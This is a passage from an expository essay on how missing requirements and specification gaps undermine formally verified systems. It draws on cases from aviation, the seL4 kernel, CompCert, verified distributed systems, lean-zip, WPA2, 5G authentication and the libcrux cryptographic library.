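The case fits what Jackson, in *Problem Analysis and Structure*, calls the initialisation concern: when a system starts operating, the state recorded in the machine must match the state of the world. A formal notation lets an engineer declare an initial state, but, as Jackson puts it, "deeming is not the same as doing". The lander's memory recorded a touchdown when the lander was still 40 metres above the ground.

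The software had no requirement to discard all earlier touchdown signals before it first acted on the sensors. The engineers who tested the legs knew about the false signals and could have asked for this requirement. Implementing it would have taken very little code.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. The first time, it reached 8.4 degrees nose-down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many thrown against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report in 2011.

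One of three air data units had begun to send false spikes in the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight control computers push the nose down when they detect a high value. A single faulty unit should not have been able to trigger this, because the computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2 and compared each unit's value with the median of all three.

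If unit 1 or unit 2 differed too much from the median, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the discrepancy lasted longer than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, they returned to the current average after the 1.2 seconds. This handled a single short spike and a unit that failed permanently.

It did not handle two short spikes separated by the wrong interval. Suppose the first spike lasts half a second. The computers hold the old value until 1.2 seconds after the spike began, and they do not reject the unit because the spike was short. If a second spike is present when the hold ends, it enters the calculation. A false reading of 50 degrees averaged with a true one of 2 gives 26, which is far too high for normal flight.

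The computers carried out the algorithm as its designers intended. A proof could have shown that the code implemented the algorithm and that the algorithm rejected any single spike. The useful property to check was the more general one that no sequence of values from one faulty unit can cause a large nose-down command. A model checker might well have found the two-spike sequence as a counterexample, since the timing logic is small. Qantas 72 is therefore a stronger case for formal methods than the landing at Warsaw, provided that someone states the general property first.

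Any pilot or flight control engineer would have agreed that one faulty unit must not put the aircraft into a dive, whatever the pattern of its errors. An interview with an expert would probably have produced that general requirement, but not a test case with this particular pattern of spikes. The investigators never established what made the unit produce the spikes, and they knew of only three occasions on which units of this type had failed in this way, all from 2006 onwards. They found no other case in which the algorithm's weakness had led to a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Airbus later changed the algorithm. False angle-of-attack readings also set off the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software acted on a single sensor.

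### The reversal logic of TCAS II

TCAS II is a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two equipped aircraft come too close, their units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. The advice works if both crews follow it, or if one crew does nothing and the other moves far enough. The danger arises when a crew does the opposite of what its unit advises.

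On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154 were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. TCAS II told the Boeing's crew to descend, and they did. It told the Tupolev's crew to climb, but an air traffic controller who had noticed the conflict late was telling them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The aircraft collided while both were descending, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

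The version then in use, 7.0, could reverse its advice during an encounter, but not while the two aircraft were within 100 feet of each other's altitude. Two aircraft that start level and descend together may stay within that band until they collide. The units' rules for this situation were to keep the existing advice, so the specification was complete in the sense that every input had an output. Researchers had written a formal specification of TCAS II in the early 1990s and checked it for this kind of completeness, but such a check accepts any response, including a bad one.

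The German investigators (2004) put most of the blame on other failures. The controller noticed the conflict too late, the Tupolev's crew descended despite TCAS advice to climb, and the international rules on whether a crew should obey TCAS or the controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. The reversal logic was a last defence that might still have worked after these failures.

The designers' assumption that crews follow the advice is an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense, because it prescribes what people should do and the machine cannot enforce it. Jackson classes pilots as "biddable", meaning that one can instruct but not compel them. Jackson's remedy is to design the main function on the assumption that pilots comply, and to treat non-compliance as a separate problem. Version 7.0 had the beginnings of a design for non-compliance, but it did not cover two aircraft at nearly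 the same altitude.

The missing requirement was that TCAS must reverse its advice to both crews in time if one crew moves against that advice and the aircraft are still converging, even when they are at almost the same altitude. Controllers and pilots could have told the designers that crews sometimes obey a person rather than a machine. An incident in January 2001 had already shown this, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend against TCAS advice to climb. About 100 people were injured.

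Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had proposed a change to the reversal logic before the collision at Überlingen. According to its later analysis, the changed logic would have told the Boeing to climb, which would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had complied and the Tupolev had kept descending. The standards bodies published the correction as version 7.1 in 2008. This version monitors whether a crew is following its advice and, if not, reverses the advice to both aircraft. The European Union required existing aircraft to have it by December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident. Getting a missing requirement into every aircraft can take longer than discovering it. The designers of ACAS X, the successor family that includes ACAS Xu for drones, compute the advice from a model that includes the possibility that pilots do not comply.

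### How common such faults are

Four accidents can show how a missing requirement causes harm, but not how often this happens. The most cited numbers come from two 1990s studies.

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory classified 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, and traced them back through the development process. Just over half of the errors could endanger the spacecraft. Most of these dangerous errors were functional faults, in which the software did the wrong thing, or interface faults, in which it interacted incorrectly with the rest of the system. Engineers' failure to recognise or understand a requirement caused 62% of the dangerous functional faults on Voyager and 79% on Galileo.

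These percentages do not mean that most bugs are requirement errors. The sample contains only errors found during integration and system testing. Programmers had already tested the individual modules and removed many ordinary coding mistakes, so misunderstandings between teams were bound to make up a larger share of what remained. The category also includes written requirements that somebody misread, which is a different problem from requirements that nobody wrote. Lutz's comparison between dangerous and harmless errors in the sample is more reliable, because both groups went through the same tests. The dangerous errors more often came from misunderstood requirements and interfaces.

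In *Out of Control* (first published in 1995), the UK Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and assigned each to the phase in which its main cause arose. Specification accounted for 15 incidents, or 44%. Changes after the system entered service accounted for seven, design and implementation for five, operation and maintenance for five, and installation and commissioning for two.

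The Executive warned against generalising from so few cases. The 34 incidents were not a random sample, since they had come to the Executive's attention and were ones its staff could learn from. Even if they had been random, the true share of specification faults could plausibly be anywhere between 29% and 61%. Many of the incidents also involved equipment other than software. The ranking of causes is still informative. Specification faults caused three times as many of these incidents as design and implementation, the phase that a proof about code would address. The seven incidents caused by later changes are also relevant, because a change to a plant can make an assumption false while the specification stays the same.

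Newer studies also found missing requirements but have similar limits. Lutz and Carmen Mikulski, in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (2004), examined nearly 200 anomalies on seven spacecraft in flight, which avoids the bias of studying only errors found in testing. They report that the anomalies often revealed requirements nobody had recognised before launch, and that the triggers included rare events and ageing hardware. Lorraine Prokop of NASA, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (2024), reviewed 55 well-known aerospace incidents and attributed about 40% to absent code, meaning that a requirement was missing or that the software had no way to handle an unanticipated situation. Prokop's sample is recent and broad, but it contains only well-known incidents, and a strange omission is more likely to become well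 known than a routine bug that a crew worked around.

All of these studies also depend on hindsight. After almost any accident, an investigator can name a missing requirement that would have prevented it. At Warsaw, one analyst might record a specification fault, another a piloting error, and a third a weather service that reported the wind too late, and the official report supports all three. The share of incidents attributed to specification therefore depends partly on how willing the analyst is to look behind the immediate cause. A firmer estimate would need two analysts to classify the same incidents independently, and a count of comparable systems that ran without trouble. None of these four studies provides such a count.

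## Verified kernels, compilers and distributed systems

Unlike most aerospace software, some distributed systems, operating-system kernels and compilers have machine-checked proofs, and people have searched them hard for faults.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers so that it keeps working if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol that keeps their copies of the data in agreement even when messages arrive late, twice or not at all. Such protocols are hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified research prototypes.

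| System | Protocol | Intended guarantee | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | MultiPaxos | Clients see what a single server would show them | 34,000 lines |
| Verdi | Raft | Clients see what a single server would show them | 54,000 lines |
| Chapar | Two algorithms for a replicated data store | A client that sees an effect can also see its cause | 20,000 lines |

The researchers read the code and specifications, looked for assumptions that might be false, and tested them. They built a fuzzer, a tool that subjects a program to many unusual conditions. Theirs duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and produced spurious operating-system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems.

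The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They found no protocol bugs, although they spent more than eight months looking specifically for them.

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang. Most came from a false assumption about the environment. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost data.

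One crash occurred in code generated from a verified function. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the function built a list of everything it had missed, calling itself once per entry until it ran out of stack memory. The proof covered which list the function returns, but not how much memory it needs.

The worst tool bug made IronFleet's build program accept anything, even a program that asserted "false". The prover crashed because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The verifier's output contained one message reporting no errors and then a second reporting the crash, but the build program stopped reading after the first.

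### A specification that allowed counting twice

IronFleet's specification bug concerns repeated requests. Suppose several servers jointly maintain a counter that stands at 5.

1. A client asks the servers to add one.
2. The servers raise the counter to 6 and reply, but the network loses the reply.
3. The client cannot tell a lost reply from a lost request, so it sends the request again.
4. The servers should recognise the repeat and leave the counter at 6. If they don't, it goes to 7, although the client wanted to add one only once.

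IronFleet's code handled repeated requests correctly, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the check for repeats, and the verifier still accepted the program. They also combined the specification with one for a counter and proved that the result allowed the counter to have any value after a single operation.

The developers answered that they had known about the omission, that their guarantee did not include executing each request exactly once, and that the application could filter out repeats. They added a comment to the source code. Fonseca and colleagues still count the omission as a bug because applications generally expect exactly-once execution from such a library. No server had misbehaved, so the practical risk was that a programmer could later break the check by accident and the verifier would not detect it.

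The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that anyone who can see a post announcing a photo can also see the photo. It checked the post a second time instead, so the check could never fail.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing totals, since the verified prototypes have fewer features and far fewer users. But the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked. The sample also shows that such a proof would cover little of a deployed system, as 390 of the 555 bugs were in storage and management tools.

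Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A fault in verified code survives only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching one, while a single mistake is enough in the shim layer. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The microkernel seL4 has been used much more than these prototypes. Its developers finished the main proof in 2009, after about 25 person-years of work. The proof shows that the kernel's C code can do only what an abstract specification allows. Later proofs show that the specification enforces integrity (no program changes data without permission) and confidentiality (no program learns another's data without permission). For some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so users don't need to trust the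 compiler.

According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs take the following for granted:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The kernel manages the caches and the address-translation hardware correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not misbehave.
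- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow.

The developers write of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case."

seL4's developers report no functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. This is the project's own account, but outsiders can inspect the code and proofs, and the kernel has been in use for over a decade.

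Even without a defect, the kernel might not do what a programmer expects from its manual. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) notes that nobody has proved the abstract specification matches the manual's English descriptions of the system calls. For example, one call lets a program wait for a signal from another program. Developers of verified applications need a precondition and postcondition for this call, including a frame condition that the kernel changes nothing else the caller can see. The proof must also allow for whatever other programs do during the wait. Sison knows of no earlier kernel project that had proved such conditions for a call that waits on another program, and reports that the first such proofs for seL4 are almost complete.

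### Why the isolation proof did not cover timing

In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented the confidentiality proof in *seL4*. They assumed a strong attacker who controls all the application software, knows the code and configuration of the whole system, and may execute any instructions or kernel calls. The proof shows that, if the system is set up as required, this attacker cannot read or deduce the contents of a partition that the security policy keeps secret. It covers storage channels, in which one program changes something that another can read, but explicitly excludes timing channels.

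A processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, makes such a channel possible. Suppose a malicious program, the Trojan, can access a secret bit, and a second program, the spy, runs on the same processor but cannot access the Trojan's memory.

1. The spy reads its own data, which fills the cache.
2. The Trojan runs. To send a 1, it reads enough of its own memory to push the spy's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
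3. The spy reads its own data again and measures how long this takes. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

Neither program touches memory that belongs to the other, and the spy reads the same values in both cases. Only the time differs, and according to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the seL4 proofs have "no concept of time". The theorem is therefore true even though the secret leaks, as in the password example.

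Murray and colleagues deliberately left out timing channels. They argued that designers could reduce how much information passed through these channels on ordinary hardware, but could not close them fully. They also described one in seL4's own scheduler, where a program could overrun its time slice by making a system call just before the switch to the next partition.

Researchers traditionally considered covert channels a lesser threat because they need an insider to send the information. The Spectre attack, made public in 2018, weakened that argument. It made the processor speculatively run fragments of the victim's own code, and those fragments sent the information.

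Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, restated the goal. An operating system should prevent one program's activity from affecting another's timing, and should treat this as a basic duty, just like protecting memory. They derived five requirements for programs that share a processor core:

- The kernel clears the core's caches and other hidden state whenever it switches between security domains.
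- Each domain has its own copy of the kernel, because the kernel's code and data also occupy the cache.
- Access to any remaining shared kernel data is predictable enough that nobody can use it to signal.
- Clearing the caches always takes the worst-case time. Otherwise its duration would reveal how much data the previous program had changed.
- The kernel disables interrupts or divides them between domains, except for the timer that ends a time slice.

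Clearing a large cache that several cores share takes too long, so the kernel gives each domain memory that maps to a different part of the cache.

A kernel can do all this only if the processor supports it. According to Sison, the x86 and Arm processors tested had no instruction for clearing some of the hidden state, so some channels could not be closed. The seL4 researchers therefore want processor makers to accept a new contract between hardware and software. Cheshire, an experimental processor platform, now has the features they need, including an instruction that clears the core's state and then waits until a fixed time.

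The proof also needs new groundwork. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, 2023) formalises time protection so that it can connect to the earlier confidentiality proofs. Those proofs were about the abstract specification, and they carried over to the C code because the code does only what the specification allows. This reasoning fails for timing, which depends on the memory addresses a program touches, because they determine what ends up in the cache. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) explains that a program can behave like one that stays within certain addresses without staying within them itself. In July 2026 the proof for seL4 was still in progress. Once complete, it will hold only on hardware that satisfies the contract, so it will replace a missing requirement with an assumption about the hardware that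 somebody has to check.

### CompCert and random testing

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program does. Yang and colleagues tested it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the tests exposed more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert.

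CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its front end, the part that reads the source program, which the proof did not then cover. Yang and colleagues found no errors in its verified optimisation passes, although every other compiler they tested had bugs at that stage. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert's development version for six years of processor time without finding any wrong-code bugs.

Two of the bugs arose because CompCert's model of PowerPC processors left out the 16-bit limit on numbers in certain instructions. The compiler could therefore produce an instruction with a number too large to fit, and its proof was still valid. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected the instruction.

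In 2022, David Monniaux and Sylvain Boulmé reviewed CompCert's trusted base for places where an error could still lead to wrong code. They pointed to the models of the source and target languages, and to the way the compiler calls algorithms written outside the proof assistant.

### The dispute over lean-zip

lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib written in the proof assistant Lean, which is also a programming language. AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs in early 2026. According to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, the main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original data.

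This is a useful property but a weak specification. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The property also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, but decompressors in everyday use also open files from other sources, some of which are damaged or malicious.

The blogger kirancodes tested lean-zip on such files in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the tests would not learn the code was verified and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory fault in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

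One flaw was in the archive parser, the part that reads ZIP files. Nobody had proved anything about this part. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the parser requested that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash, which an attacker could use to disable a service. The ordinary unzip program checks the recorded size first.

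The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may write far more data than that, overwriting other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released until then, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it too.

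In a Hacker News thread titled *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, several readers called the title misleading. They argued that the proof had no flaw and that the bugs were in the unverified part of the system. One compared the title to blaming a Java program for a bug in the Java runtime. kirancodes replied that the whole compiled program is a fair target, especially if somebody advertises it as verified, and that a user who loses money to an attack will not care which layer failed.

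The critics are right that neither bug contradicts the theorem. But the bugs do count against de Moura's (2026) description of lean-zip in *Lean*, a talk given weeks before the tests: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The theorem had a size limit and did not cover files from elsewhere. The dispute probably would not have arisen if the announcement had specified which property was proved, as Keles recommends.

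### How the cases compare

In each of these projects, a long search found no violation of a proved property while the proof's assumptions held. The faults that did appear need different remedies. Bugs in Verdi's recovery code and lean-zip's parser were ordinary programming errors, which developers could remove by extending the proofs to that code. CompCert's missing 16-bit limit and the memory exhaustion in Verdi came from models that allowed more than the real machine does. Further proof against the same specification would not have removed IronFleet's repeated requests or seL4's timing channels.

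The prover itself can also have bugs. In July 2026 someone published a false proof that Lean accepted, and Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another such bug in September. Both bugs took deliberate effort to exploit, so they matter most when whoever supplies a proof has a reason to cheat.

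Missing requirements are probably more common than these searches suggest, because a fuzzer can easily detect a crash but not a violation of a requirement that nobody has stated. Only two of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in specifications, and neither made a server misbehave. In *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, Ji looked for specification gaps directly by altering verified code and checking whether it still passed verification. This helped confirm 13 blind spots in the specification of one open-source project and 21 in another.

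## Verified cryptographic protocols and libraries

A cryptographic specification has to describe an attacker as well as a goal. IronFleet's specification allowed servers to count a request twice if the network lost a reply. An attacker can block the reply on purpose, and will look for any harmful behaviour the written goals permit.

Protocol researchers usually assume an attacker who controls the whole network. This attacker can read, delete, delay, alter and resend any message and make up new ones, but cannot decrypt a message or forge a signature without the key. This last restriction is called perfect cryptography. Tamarin, a widely used protocol prover, checks every run that such an attacker could cause, over any number of sessions. If it finishes, it returns either an attack or a proof that the protocol meets its stated goal.

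Even against a strong attacker, a goal can be too weak. Basin, Radomirović and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication*, give a small example in which A sends B a message together with a code that only holders of a shared key can compute. The goal is

∀m, i. Received(m)@i ⇒ ∃j. Sent(m)@j ∧ j < i

which means that if B receives m at time i, then A sent m at some earlier time j. Suppose m is an order to pay £100. An attacker can record it and deliver it ten times, and the goal still holds, because all ten receipts match the one sending. Researchers call this goal non-injective agreement. Injective agreement is stronger and requires a separate sending for each receipt.

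### Key reinstallation in WPA2

In 2017, the WPA2 protocol secured practically every password-protected Wi-Fi network. When a laptop joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, and both sides derive a fresh encryption key from them. They then install the key, which means they start encrypting with it. Each encrypted message uses a number called a nonce, which must never repeat under the same key. The laptop gets its nonces from a counter, and installing a key resets the counter.

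A proof published in 2005 established that WPA2's four-way handshake keeps the key secret and that each side is talking to the right partner. A separate proof showed that the encryption method is secure as long as nonces don't repeat. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a client install the same key again. This reset the client's nonce counter, so the client reused nonces and the attacker could decrypt its traffic.

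Both theorems were true, and the attacker never learned the key or impersonated anyone in the handshake. But the handshake proof did not model when or how often a client installs the key, and the encryption proof assumed fresh nonces. Neither proof included the requirement that a client must never reset the counter for a key it has already used. In Zave and Jackson's terms, fresh nonces were part of the domain knowledge K for the encryption proof, and nobody had shown that the rest of the protocol made K true. The assumption could fail even without an attacker, if radio noise destroyed the last message of a handshake.

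Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* defends the original proofs. It argues that their authors left this behaviour out deliberately, and that a proof with a clear scope shows other researchers where they still need to look. It criticises researchers who claim after such a proof to have "proved this protocol secure". It also blames the standards body IEEE for charging for the standard, a point it credits to Matthew Green's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). The defence is fair to the theorems, but 12 years passed before anyone found the fault in the part they left open.

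The first repairs to WPA2 were not proven secure either. Vanhoef and Piessens argued informally for their countermeasures, and IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that bypassed both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. Building it took about a year of work.

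Cremers and colleagues let the attacker in their model learn a key from any two different messages encrypted with that key and the same nonce, rather than adding a requirement that a particular key never repeats a nonce. This is harsher than reality, but it covers nonce reuse under every key in the model, including keys for which nobody would have thought to write a requirement. They found the attacks in the model without countermeasures, and used Tamarin to prove that the keys stay secret with the later countermeasures. They list their assumptions, including that a client remembers only the latest group key, so their proof does not cover some reinstallations of older group keys.

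### What the 5G standard left unstated

When a phone joins a 5G network, it usually authenticates with a protocol called 5G AKA. The protocol involves the phone, the serving network, whose mast the phone is using, and the home network, which is the subscriber's own carrier. At the end, the phone and the serving network should share a session key, and the serving network should be able to identify the account to charge.

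The standards group 3GPP describes all this in prose. Basin and colleagues extracted the goals and the attacker's powers from 722 pages in four documents. For each goal, they looked for the smallest set of assumptions that makes it true. They proved the goal under one set, then showed that it fails if any one assumption is dropped. Tamarin took about five hours to process the resulting 124 statements, but understanding the standard took several person-months.

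The standard omits some security goals. It does not clearly say that the session key must stay secret, which Basin and colleagues treat as obvious. It also does not require the phone and the serving network to agree on the session key, although establishing that key is the purpose of the protocol. Basin and colleagues wanted injective agreement on the key, because otherwise an attacker might get both sides to reuse an old key and then replay a user's data. The home network is supposed to get confirmation that its subscriber is attached to a particular serving network, but an attachment in an earlier session would satisfy the written requirement.

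The standard also left out the assumption that the channel between the home network and the serving network keeps each session's messages together. The home network sends the session key in one message and the subscriber's identity in a later one. If the networks are running two sessions at once, nothing in the standard ties the identity to the right key, so the serving network could charge one subscriber for another's calls. An earlier draft had sent both items together, but 3GPP separated them in March 2018. As far as Basin and colleagues know, the aim was to protect subscribers by letting the home network wait for proof that the phone was present before revealing its owner's identity to a possibly dishonest serving network. The change improved privacy but removed the link between identity and key, which nobody had written down as a requirement. Basin and colleagues proposed either stating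 the assumption about the channel or adding an identifier to the last message.

The standard also aimed to protect subscribers from tracking only by a passive attacker, who listens but never transmits. Analysis with Tamarin proved that 5G AKA meets this goal, but also showed that an attacker who transmits can recognise a phone seen earlier. Such attackers are realistic, because anyone can build a 4G base station from freely available software and hardware. The attack depends on how a phone responds when its counter doesn't match the network's. 3GPP's own proof for the 3G version of the protocol could not have revealed the attack, because it assumed that the counters always match.

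*It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) says that 3GPP fixed the reported flaws except for the tracking attack, which the current design cannot easily prevent. It adds that complete verification is "effectively impossible" because protocol designers rarely write down all the properties and environment assumptions. Incomplete verification can still be worth the effort, as in the 5G study, where the billing fault came to light before most networks had deployed the protocol.

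### A faulty definition of zero knowledge

Researchers can also choose the right goal but define it wrongly. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the witness, the secret that makes it true. Someone might, for example, prove they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. Such a protocol needs completeness (an honest prover succeeds), soundness (nobody can prove a false statement) and zero knowledge (the verifier learns nothing about the witness).

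In 2023, researchers published an implementation of the cryptographic protocol Line-Point Zero-Knowledge. They had proved three properties of the protocol in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, and generated the code from the verified model. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) found that two of the three guarantees did not hold; Pereira had also worked on the 2023 implementation.

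The soundness proof contained a mistake, and an attacker could make an honest verifier accept a false statement. The zero-knowledge fault was in the definition, which the researchers had taken from a formal model that was inadequate for a class of non-interactive protocols. Under that definition, a verifier could recover the witness. Checking only whether the proof steps follow would miss this fault. A faulty definition also affects the proofs of other projects that reuse it. Oechsner and colleagues found a further gap in the pen-and-paper proof on which the EasyCrypt version was based, though whether it matters depends on how one reads the protocol and its security claim.

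### libcrux and the constant 1664

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. The library includes ML-KEM, a method for establishing shared keys, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme. Both are US government standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance".

In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography, began publishing reports of faults in Cryspen's libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Later versions of the paper and his posts call Cryspen "CE Labs".

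The nine include a mismatch between versions of the code for different processors, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another fault could cause nonce reuse, the same problem as in WPA2. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains that the hpke-rs library numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter but checked for overflow against 2⁹⁶ − 1, which a 32-bit counter cannot reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would return to zero and the library would reuse its nonces.

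A third fault was in the verification of ML-DSA signatures. In the smallest version of the scheme, a verifier must reject a signature if any of certain numbers in it reaches 130,994. The code set the limit at 262,066, but the format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) points out that libcrux would accept some signatures that every correct implementation rejects. Cryspen fixed the fault in March and credited the finder.

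The four faults in specifications and proofs are more unusual. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes one in the specification of ML-KEM. The scheme works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, it compresses some of them to d bits, and later expands a compressed value y by multiplying it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Integer division on a computer always rounds down, so a programmer gets ordinary rounding by first adding half the divisor. The divisor here is 2ᵈ, and half of it is 2ᵈ⁻¹:

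⌊(3329 · y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification added 1664 instead. That is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3329, and the author seems to have copied it from there. With d = 1 and y = 0, the correct formula gives ⌊1/2⌋ = 0, while the specification gives 1664/2 = 832.

| d | Compressed value | Correct result | Result in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
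| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The specification disagrees with the standard on every input for every d up to 10. At d = 11, the two agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0, so Symbolic Software's statement that they disagree on every input is wrong in that case.

The Rust code used the correct constant, so libcrux computed the right results. An attempt to prove that the code meets the specification would have failed and exposed the error. But the build system listed the module containing that proof among those it "admits", meaning that the verifier accepts their proofs without checking them. The error had been there since August 2024. A round-trip theorem like lean-zip's would not have exposed it at d = 1, because the specification's own compression rule turns 832 back into 0 and 2,496 back into 1.

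Two of the other faults survived for the same reason. In one, the encryption specification left out a conversion step that the decryption specification included 30 lines later. In the other, a lemma stated that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit into a single bit.

The fourth was a definition of multiplication that computed x · x instead of x · y. Checking every proof would not have revealed this, because the definition was hidden from the prover, which relied on unproved axioms about multiplication instead. Symbolic Software concludes that any proof built on these axioms is worthless. That probably goes too far, since the axioms describe what the processor does. But they contradict the definition, so a proof that used both could prove any statement, even a false one.

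### Cryspen's reply

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), answered that a library can use formal verification and still have bugs. His main evidence is HACL*, an older verified library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Its tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified sources, and 1,800 lines of unverified C connect this code to the platform. In nine years, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 unverified lines. Fonseca and colleagues saw a similar pattern in distributed systems. Bhargavan also stressed that libcrux was a pre-release with verified and unverified parts, and said that its repository documented which parts were verified.

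Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software published the decompression error in response. His statement still holds if taken literally, because none of the four faults made the library compute a wrong result. But the project's status table listed the affected modules as fully verified although the build system was not checking their proofs. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that switched on the slower proofs, including the one with the false lemma. Kobeissi's evidence on this point is specific and public, and Bhargavan does not address it in his post.

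The two sides also disagreed about conduct. Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen had blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and later adopted them under the chief executive's name. Cryspen's advisory of 12 February, in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), does credit Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems. Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes a critic who thought Kobeissi's behaviour disproportionate. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan later conceded that "we did not do great with these advisories".

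Kobeissi's paper also examines Amazon's verified cryptographic library and finds the same types of failure. The two projects differ in how well they document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically. This suggests that better documentation and automatic proof runs would have prevented much of the trouble at Cryspen.

### Unchecked proofs and missing requirements

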